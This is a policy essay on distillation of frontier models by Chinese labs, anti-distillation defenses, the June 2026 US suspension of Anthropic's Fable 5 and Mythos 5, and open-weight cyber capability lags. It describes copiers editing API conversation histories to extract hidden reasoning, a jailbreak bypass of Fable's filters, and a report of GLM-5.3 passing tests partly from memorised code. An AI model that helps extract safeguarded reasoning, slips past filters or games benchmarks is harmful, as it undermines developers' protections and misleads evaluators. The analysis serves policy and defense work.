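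Hiding a model's reasoning makes each stolen answer less useful for training a copy. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full trace. In *The Distillation Game*, student models learned less from summaries than from full traces, but the summaries still helped. Hiding the reasoning also makes the model's work harder to check, for example when an engineer is trying to find where a calculation went wrong. Academics lose research material too. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that prominent early work on reasoning used Gemini's traces before Google hid them.

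Copiers have also found ways to recover hidden reasoning. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A developer should therefore watch for such trial runs, which are much smaller and easier to stop than the campaigns that follow.

Blocking edits to the conversation history closes one of those routes. A program calling a model through an API normally resends the earlier conversation with each request, and copiers changed that history to make Claude reveal its reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering the instructions, tools or messages that precede a piece of reasoning. Honest programmers also edit histories, for example to remove an early mistake or shorten a long conversation, and some will have to redesign their software. The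 rule doesn't affect existing accounts, but stolen keys to those accounts may become more valuable as a result.

When Fable's distillation filter flags a request, Opus answers it instead. This is a mild penalty for an honest user, such as someone generating thousands of similar test questions, and also for a copier, since most of the copying campaigns Anthropic described were targeting Opus anyway. When Anthropic is confident that requests belong to a campaign, it imposes a heavier penalty by blocking them and banning the accounts.

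The three US agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. Researchers want changes that greatly weaken the student but barely reduce the teacher's accuracy, a goal that *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) states formally. Early methods often made the text hard to read. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight*, one inserted nonsense words and fell into loops, and another changed topic abruptly. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes a lighter method that corrupts the style of the text, because earlier research found that students gain much of their reasoning ability by imitating style. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) aims to weaken students trained on answers collected through many accounts, without reducing the quality of any honest user's answers. In tests with an open-weight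 teacher, the students did worse and individual answers stayed good.

If a method like that works on commercial models, developers should adopt it. Secretly putting errors into answers is riskier, because an honest customer would be more likely than a copier to use the bad answer. A bank wrongly suspected of copying could receive faulty code and have no reason to check it, whereas the agencies themselves report that Chinese companies test for altered answers. Refusing with a notice is much safer, even though it also lets the copier know they have been detected.

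### How much of the progress comes from copying

Nobody outside the accused companies has measured how much distillation improved their models. The exchange counts support a serious accusation about access, and perhaps about the training data, but they don't support an estimate of how much worse Kimi K3 or Qwen would have been without Claude. CNAS, which thinks copying is a major threat, says a direct measurement would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and that outsiders have neither the original model nor the data.

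CNAS bases its case on indirect evidence. Chinese AI companies compete fiercely, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for them to spend so much effort on something that didn't work. A researcher at Fudan University has said that Chinese companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". China's industry for producing expert training data is also less developed, so companies may be getting that data from American models instead. Using someone else's model also saves their scarce chips for other work.

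The volume of data is large enough to matter. Lambert estimates in Interconnects that the February campaigns produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. His team used about 20 billion tokens for one stage of training its Olmo 3 model. The argument from competition is weaker than it looks, because access through resellers is cheap and a stolen key costs the user nothing, so a company might reasonably run a huge campaign for a modest gain.

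Lambert agrees that this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but doubts that it was crucial. Copying answers is most useful early in training or when a company enters a new field. After that, the student has to improve through reinforcement learning on its own attempts. This stage uses most of the computing, and answers from another model can't replace it. Researchers have also found that a stronger teacher sometimes produces a worse student. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly calls copied data helpful but "far from being the primary driver of progress" for Chinese companies.

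DeepSeek was an important example for the skeptics. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) noted in July that DeepSeek had some of China's best models despite having made far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax. Anthropic's September figures weaken that argument because they show DeepSeek making 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks. But those exchanges took place in July 2026, so they can't explain the models DeepSeek was already known for. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning.

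Epoch AI, whose estimate falls between the two sides, tentatively concludes that distillation could let a company reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing power, and save even more on narrow skills. That probably wouldn't close the gap between the leading American companies and some Chinese ones, which had about a tenth as much computing power. A company with a tenth as much that needed only a quarter as much would still be at a 2.5-fold disadvantage. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy, and some of it comes from companies distilling their own models, which is easier than copying a competitor's through an API.

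The public evidence for the accusation about Kimi K3 is weaker than for the general one. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5 on a large scale. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a new model in 15 days, because Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15. Xian had the wrong release date for Fable. It first came out on June 9 and returned on July 1 after being offline for most of the time in between, so Moonshot had only about 17 days of access before K3's launch.

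That is enough time to collect data for a final round of training, but not to build a model around it. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher. In September, Anthropic described only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu, though the agencies may have evidence they haven't published. K3 more plausibly learned something from Opus, since Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July and said most of the customer requests Moonshot passed on went to Opus.

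China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the agencies' advisory by calling distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). That description is accurate, and American companies use distillation too. Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models and that AI companies generally distill each other's models. But the ministry's response doesn't address the fake accounts, the stolen keys or the customers whose private data went to Claude without their knowledge.

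Most people who argue about this have something to gain. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, while Lambert builds open models that depend on legal distillation. The evidence suggests that copying probably saves a follower time and computing power, especially in areas where the follower is weak, but that a capable company could continue without it. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that closing off Mythos, Fable and later models would temporarily set back some Chinese companies and hurt small independent ones most.

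### Sanctions and bills

The US government began to act against distillation in April 2026. On April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish foreign companies that extract American models' abilities without authorization. The next day the White House promised in a memorandum to help American companies defend themselves. On July 21 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. Such traces could show that a company trained on American models' text, but not how the company got the text or how much the text helped.

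The word "theft" in the bill's title is legally doubtful. Sokhansanj argues that distillation copies no copyrighted code, and that nobody holds copyright in text a model wrote on its own. Patent law doesn't cover distillation either. Trade secret law protects only information that its owner keeps secret, and any customer can see a model's ordinary answers. Sokhansanj accepted that full hidden reasoning would be a different case, but wrote in July that there was no evidence that copiers had obtained it. In September Anthropic reported that several had, so the trade secret argument is now stronger than it was in July.

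Fraud is easier to target than distillation itself. Breaking a company's terms of service generally isn't enough for a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. But a company may be breaking that law if it keeps returning under false names or with other people's credentials after the developer has cut it off. Fedasiuk would likewise impose sanctions for large-scale fraud but not for distillation, since every AI company uses it and nobody could enforce a ban. Such a rule would also spare American academics and small companies that train models on answers they paid for.

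Sanctions could hurt a company such as Alibaba, which has a lot of foreign business, more than a small reseller that can reopen under another name. They would also come too late for any model whose weights are already public. Sokhansanj wants the government to find out first how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities, and suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation do this. It could train small student models on answers from Opus and Fable, with and without the filtered subjects, and test what they learn about biology and hacking. This would test Anthropic's claim that a model can pick up dangerous abilities from harmless answers, though it wouldn't settle how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Claude.

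## Government rules on who may use a model

Sanctions punish a company after it has copied a model, but governments have also tried to decide in advance who may use the technology. Early proposals covered customers who rent computers to train their own models. In June 2026 the US government went further and barred a class of people from calling two finished models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users belonged to that class, so it turned the models off for everybody.

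### Checking customers who train models

In 2023, American export rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but not from renting them through the cloud. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed addressing this gap with know-your-customer checks. They opposed a complete ban on renting because they expected it to push Chinese customers toward suppliers the US government couldn't monitor. A cloud company can also end a rental at any time, whereas an exported chip can't be recalled. Heim and Egan add in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that cloud companies can already measure each customer's use through their ordinary billing.

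The checks would begin at a threshold of about the total number of computing operations needed to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were leading models at the time. A customer approaching the threshold would supply its registration documents and the names of its directors and beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The cloud company would compare these with official registers, ask what the computing was for, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile, for example because of links to a country of concern or money from an unclear source. The checks would affect few customers, since training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million. Cloud companies could estimate a customer's total from the number of chips and hours used, without reading its code or data.

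Egan and Heim expected some customers to split a large project into pieces that each fall below the threshold. Bank customers split their transactions in the same way when US banks had to report those over $10,000. Cloud companies could detect split projects by comparing records, but antitrust law may limit what competitors can share. Banking history also suggests that a rule without penalties would achieve little. Banks often ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

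In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, trace it partly to an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia had broken into government networks. A company would have to collect names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and network addresses, and try to identify beneficial owners. If a foreign customer trained a large AI model, the company would also have to report how much computing the training needed, when it would start and finish, and whether the customer had suffered security breaches that could expose the model's weights.

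The proposal included resellers of cloud services, since a customer could otherwise avoid the checks by renting from one. A cloud company would have to report training that it or its resellers learned about. The department could also use "special measures" to make a company close a dangerous customer's account or refuse to open one. Some of the burden would have fallen on American customers, who were not the target, because a cloud company can't know that a customer is American without checking.

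The department planned to finish the rule by the end of 2024. In January 2025, Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order on AI that the training reports were based on. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, still treats checks on cloud customers as a proposal, made by both the Trump and Biden administrations, and calls the lack of oversight a "glaring gap".

### Extending the checks to people who call models

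Egan and Heim explicitly left out the computing that runs a finished model, and their threshold would work badly there. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token. If a model uses 100 billion parameters at a time, an exchange of 10,000 tokens takes:

2 × 100 billion × 10,000 = 2 × 10¹⁵ operations

A customer could make five billion such exchanges before reaching a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4's training. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would use about 3 percent of that. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but if Claude were ten times larger than assumed here, the exchanges would still use only about 30 percent. Getting a single working exploit would take a tiny fraction of the threshold.

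A rule on who may use a model would have to depend on which model people use and with which safeguards. It would also apply to different kinds of companies, since BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, distinguishes customer checks by cloud providers from those by AI companies. For an Anthropic model on Amazon Bedrock, lawmakers would have to decide which company checks customers, because Amazon has the account and Anthropic knows more about what the model can do.

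Regulators would also have to decide how to treat the people who use a customer's product. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website has one account and perhaps a million visitors, and asking each visitor for a passport would end most of these services. The 2024 approach to resellers could work for companies that openly resell access to a model. But the transfer stations that sell Claude in China already hide from Anthropic, so they are unlikely to file reports with the Commerce Department.

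Lawmakers could apply the legal duty only where developers loosen safeguards for vetted users, as some now do. This would make the voluntary programs at Anthropic and OpenAI a minimum standard for competitors that have no program. It wouldn't affect someone who gets past the filters on a public model, which is what worried the US government in June.

### The executive order of June 2

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on AI and cybersecurity. He told several agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". He also asked for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could choose those partners together with the government.

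The 30 days come before a release to partners, so officials would see a model earlier than if the 30 days came before public release. Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, which could help organizations that struggle with developers' own vetting. But the order contains no procedure for a model that officials find too dangerous, and it disclaims any authority to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

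The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined. It adds that a voluntary review has gaps if major developers decline to take part, or if the review period is too short to find the risks. The test measures only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify.

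### The directive of June 12

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

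The department had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security, a site on law and national security, says the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters can take effect quickly because officials don't have to publish a draft and invite comments first. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

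Officials feared that foreigners could get past Fable's filters and use the model for cyberattacks. According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass Amazon had found enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

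Anthropic described the events differently, saying that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that if one such bypass justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model, because every developer's safeguards have similar gaps.

The public evidence favors Anthropic on this bypass, because the company later named weaker models that could do the same work. But officials also had to consider whether somebody would soon find a worse bypass. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export attorney's view, calls the government's case persuasive. If a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later.

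That is a reasonable argument for a short emergency suspension, but officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities. Anthropic was also already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much of the decision was about safety.

### Why Anthropic could not apply the rule

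Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An account might contain an email address, a payment card and an employer's name, none of which shows nationality. The user's location doesn't show it either. Under the export rules, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the ban covered people who were neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and organizations incorporated elsewhere. Four invented callers illustrate the difficulty:

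| Caller | What the provider might see | Allowed under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen visiting Paris | A French network address | Yes |
| Canadian on a temporary work visa at a New York bank | A US address and a US employer | No |
| Indian citizen with a US green card | An Indian passport | Yes |
| Visitor using a shop's chatbot | The shop's API key | Depends on the visitor |

The photo ID that Anthropic requests from some users would not have solved this. An ordinary US driver's license doesn't prove citizenship, and a foreign passport doesn't rule out permanent residence. American employers have better information because they must check each new employee's right to work. Anthropic could have asked its business customers to vouch for their staff, but it couldn't have collected statements from thousands of companies on a Friday evening.

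Even a perfect check at sign-in would have missed many users. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned affected companies that a foreign employee may reach a restricted model through an internal tool, an agent, or a system that forwards prompts automatically. The firm advised them to look for aliases and fallback settings that still pointed to the two models. A token that names both the person and the agent could also carry the person's nationality, but only if every program between the person and the model passed it on.

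A chip exporter can check the buyer and delivery address before shipping, but a model provider has to decide within moments whether to answer a request, using whatever facts are attached to it. If a government bases a rule on a fact that isn't attached, the provider can only guess or refuse everyone, and it may break the law if it guesses wrong.

### Who kept access and who lost it

Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, could still use Mythos Preview, the model from April. That model had already found thousands of software flaws, but the directive had named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

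The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. Constantin concluded that this resulted from the export rule and had little to do with merit. ENISA helps European countries defend their networks, so a review of how each organization used the model would probably have placed it among the first to get access. European officials also learned that a decision in Washington could remove one of their defensive tools without any finding against them.

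Anthropic's foreign researchers were also affected. Rozenshtein points out that a rule against foreign employees could bar some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### The models return and GPT-5.6 is delayed

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on June 26 the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. More than 100 US organizations were to regain access. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the new letter, which removed the license requirement for organizations on an attached list and for their foreign employees. Anthropic could apply this rule because it already knew which accounts belonged to its Glasswing members.

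For several days, a foreign engineer at a company on the list could use Mythos 5, while an American with an ordinary subscription couldn't use Fable at all. The government had accepted an employer's standing in place of an employee's nationality, but only for Mythos 5, the less protected version of the model.

The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable returned the next day. Besides adding its new filter, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, warn it promptly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

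According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That finding about the original safeguards is hard to reconcile with a shutdown of nearly three weeks. If government researchers had run the same tests before June 12, officials might have accepted a quick repair.

OpenAI also announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, but limited access to selected partners. It hadn't planned to restrict the model and did so at the White House's request, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, which cites Politico. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

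Accounts differ on who chose GPT-5.6's first users. Wingrove and Metz say the government approved them, while OpenAI said in its announcement that it had told the government who was taking part. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) that the administration had begun deciding which companies get the newest models, as Anthropic and OpenAI had previously done themselves. A White House official told CNBC that it doesn't give approvals for private companies' releases. An organization left off a list of early users would therefore have trouble finding out whom to ask.

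In August, an official said the voluntary framework was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The text was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. ENISA and its counterparts elsewhere haven't seen the framework, so they can't plan around it.

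### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The legality of the June directive depends on whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. The "deemed export" rule in export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Giving a foreigner a model's weights would probably qualify, but Anthropic's customers never receive them.

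Harvard Law Review doubts that sending a foreigner a model's reply counts as a release of technology. The Commerce Department has said that potential access to technology isn't a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government could answer that distillation lets a customer reproduce some of a model's abilities from its replies. Harvard Law Review compares this to laboriously recovering source code from a compiled program, and the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as a deemed export. The comparison helps Anthropic, but Anthropic's own reports weaken it, because they describe companies extracting its models' abilities on an industrial scale.

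Rozenshtein sees another possible basis. Under the rules, information needed to develop or use controlled items counts as technology, so a reply that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be an export. This would support blocking dangerous replies, but to justify cutting off every foreigner from every reply, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block the dangerous ones.

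The department also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but it applied the ban to foreigners from every country. A ban limited to those users would have matched the regulation better and would not have applied to ENISA.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law didn't clearly cover such use. On June 23 the company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in a federal court in Washington, arguing among other things that a model's outputs are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions.

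### The argument over licensing

Critics on the right and left have concluded that the United States now licenses AI models without saying so. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, said in June that the voluntary order had set up an involuntary approval system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that a developer who saw what happened to Anthropic can hardly refuse a request from the same administration. OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 two weeks later fits that explanation, although the company might have agreed anyway.

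Calling the process voluntary gives developers little protection. A company that receives an informal request from the White House has no assurance of the published criteria, decision date, and right to appeal that applicants for a formal license usually get. Defenders of the administration can point out that the executive order rules out licensing, that Commerce withdrew its demand on Anthropic, and that both companies' models reached the public.

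There is a good case for letting a government stop access to a model. A developer judges its own safeguards while competitors are taking its customers, so it has a reason to be optimistic about them. Officials may know about planned attacks from intelligence they can't share, and they must answer to the public if an attack succeeds. A mistaken suspension is also easier to repair than a mistaken release. Most programmers who lost Fable could use Opus for three weeks, but nobody can reverse a successful attack on a power grid.

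Many critics accept that the government may need some power to restrict models. The Center for American Progress says Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to do so. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for such a power days before the letter arrived.

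Critics object mainly to how the administration acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes officials for applying no formal test or agreed threshold, and for acting only after customers had begun to rely on the model. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. The Brennan Center (2026) thought the ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI, and the limits on GPT-5.6 followed ten days later.

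Secrecy makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that counts its own party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the other party's. Publishing the list of partners, with exceptions for agencies whose work is secret, would be an easy way to guard against this.

Restrictions may also push users toward models that the government doesn't review. RANE warns that restrictions could slow American innovation and give an advantage to Chinese companies selling competing models. An August 2026 article on the Japanese technology site クラウド Watch, *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き*, points out that the US review excludes open-weight models. This is a serious gap. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a review before release matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

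Most of these problems need legislation. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that lacked plausible statutory support. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure, guarantee court review, and perhaps keep a power to overrule the president. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

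The First Amendment may require some of the same protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and that a court must be able to review the decision promptly. Courts have not settled how far such rules apply to an AI model's replies. If they do apply, a licensing law that included these protections would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge.

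### The European power to restrict a model

Since August 2, 2026, an EU statute has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers, according to The Next Web. The maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a structured discussion with the provider, which can offer commitments. The EU's courts can review fines. A company can read these rules before releasing a model and know which institution will decide, which Anthropic could not do in June.

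The Commission's power also concerns where a provider offers a model, which is easier to establish than nationality. A provider can identify EU customers by their billing addresses, company registrations and network locations, and stop selling to them. Some people would get around this with a foreign account. An Italian engineer in New York would keep access, and their employer wouldn't have to investigate anyone's citizenship.

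Restricting market access is still a crude way to control who may use a model. If the Commission forced Fable's withdrawal from the EU because criminals might misuse it, honest programmers and hospitals would lose it too, unless the Commission exempted vetted users. This power also lets the Commission restrict a model offered in Europe, but not restore ENISA's access to a model that the US government has told an American company to withhold.

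### What a workable order would specify

A government that needs to restrict a model quickly could avoid much of the confusion of June by settling six points in the order itself:

| | June 12 directive | A more workable order |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while some users kept Mythos Preview | Identifies the weights and every name and platform through which people can call them |
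| Configuration | Treated the filtered and less filtered versions alike | States which safeguards would make access lawful again |
| Class of user | All foreign nationals, including Anthropic's staff | Uses a group that providers can recognize, such as listed organizations |
| Proof | Required nationality, which Anthropic couldn't verify | States what evidence is enough and who must keep it |
| Deadline | Immediate | Gives each group a start time, and expires unless officials renew it |
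| Appeal | Anthropic negotiated with officials in private | Gives affected parties a prompt hearing before someone independent |

Officials could give a developer a way to end the suspension by naming the safeguards they require. For example, they could demand a filter that blocks the reported bypass in 99 percent of tests, and name the body that will run the tests. They would have to keep the test cases confidential, because a public description of the bypass would help attackers. They would also need to check that the filter blocks close variations of those cases, or the developer could tune it to pass the test without making the model much safer.

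The government should rely for proof on whoever already has the information. If nationality matters, an employer could sign a statement about the staff it allows to use the model, with penalties for lying. The developer would check only whether the employer had signed. Some employers would make mistakes, and some might exclude foreign workers unnecessarily to protect themselves, so an order based on a user's organization or purpose would usually be better. The order should also exempt the developer's security staff, whatever their nationality, while they repair the safeguards.

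Advance notice is harder to arrange. If the government announces on Monday that access will end on Friday, an attacker has four days to use the model as much as possible. Officials could block the general public immediately but give known defenders, such as hospitals and utilities, several days to switch. An emergency order might last 14 days, and officials would need written evidence that the danger remains to renew it. A short limit would make officials complete their tests quickly, although a complicated bypass might take longer to assess.

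An appeal needs a judge who can read classified evidence, as judges on the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already do. Otherwise officials could defeat any challenge by classifying their reasons. Customers who lose access should also be able to make their case at the hearing. Anthropic could send a co-founder to meet the Commerce secretary, but a foreign hospital that depended on Anthropic's model had no comparable way to be heard.

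## Judging whether a restriction reduces harm

A judge who heard such an appeal would have to decide whether cutting off a model prevents more harm than it causes. Developers face the same question whenever they set up a gate. A rough formula helps, mainly because it makes people state their assumptions:

harm averted = (M × B × T) − D

M is the number of harmful incidents a month that the model would make possible if anyone could call it. B is the share of them that the gate blocks, and T is the number of months until attackers can freely get an equally capable substitute. D is the harm the gate causes by shutting out people who would have used the model for defense.

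If a model would enable 10 incidents a month, the gate blocks 70 percent of them, and a substitute is six months away, the gate averts 10 × 0.7 × 6 = 42 incidents before subtracting D. If the substitute arrives after two months, that figure falls to 14.

The effect of a short lead depends on what D consists of. Suppose the excluded defenders would have prevented three incidents a month. D then grows with T, and the gate averts a net 24 incidents over six months or 8 over two, so a short lead makes it less useful but not harmful. If D is instead fixed at 20 incidents, perhaps because defenders spend the first weeks filling in applications instead of fixing software, the six-month gate still averts a net 22 incidents, but the two-month gate causes six more than it prevents.

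M is easy to overestimate, because it should include only incidents that wouldn't have happened with another model. If 10 gangs a month would use Mythos but 6 of them would have succeeded with Opus, M is 4, and the six-month gate averts about 17 incidents instead of 42.

### How far open-weight models trail

The best evidence on T comes from comparing open-weight models with older closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), used 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated company networks. Attacking one of these networks, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI concluded that the open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Distillation may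 be one reason the gap narrowed.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has made similar comparisons of general ability, first for DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and then for GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Two later estimates cover GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

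| Open-weight model | What the test covered | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| GLM-5.3 | Building exploits | About 5 | Fasano and colleagues |

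The lag varies by skill, so a single figure for it can mislead. Baptista and Chen, reporting Z.ai's results for Reuters, write that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding and confirming flaws in code, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only two months earlier. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. A developer that wanted to keep attackers from finding flaws therefore gained about two months, or 14 incidents under the assumptions above, while one that wanted to keep them from building exploits still had a lead when GLM-5.3 came out.

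That lead can also shrink quickly. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's K3 on the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 beat GLM-5.2 overall but produced no full exploits, while the best closed models averaged 20 full exploits. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the next month. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. An official who relied on the July result would have expected a much longer lead than defenders got.

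Benchmarks may exaggerate what an open-weight model can do with unfamiliar software. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had partly relied on its memory of the original code. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so this doesn't necessarily change the gap between open and closed models. GLM-5.3 also completed three of Irregular's 13 multistage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model, and refused none. Vonk reports that the model also succeeded outside set exercises, when one Anthropic researcher ran it for a day against a copy of a popular browser and gave it less than an hour of personal attention.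 It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files.

In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. By late September, Fasano and colleagues had written that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The forecast was too slow for Mythos Preview, but it could still prove right for Mythos 5. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee said that nobody can assume a safe six-month gap in cybersecurity any longer. Barry's estimate of 6 to 7 months seems to contradict them, but it comes from an index that combines many tests, while the committees pointed to Anthropic's results on exploits. The committees' evidence is more relevant to a gate that restricts exploit building.

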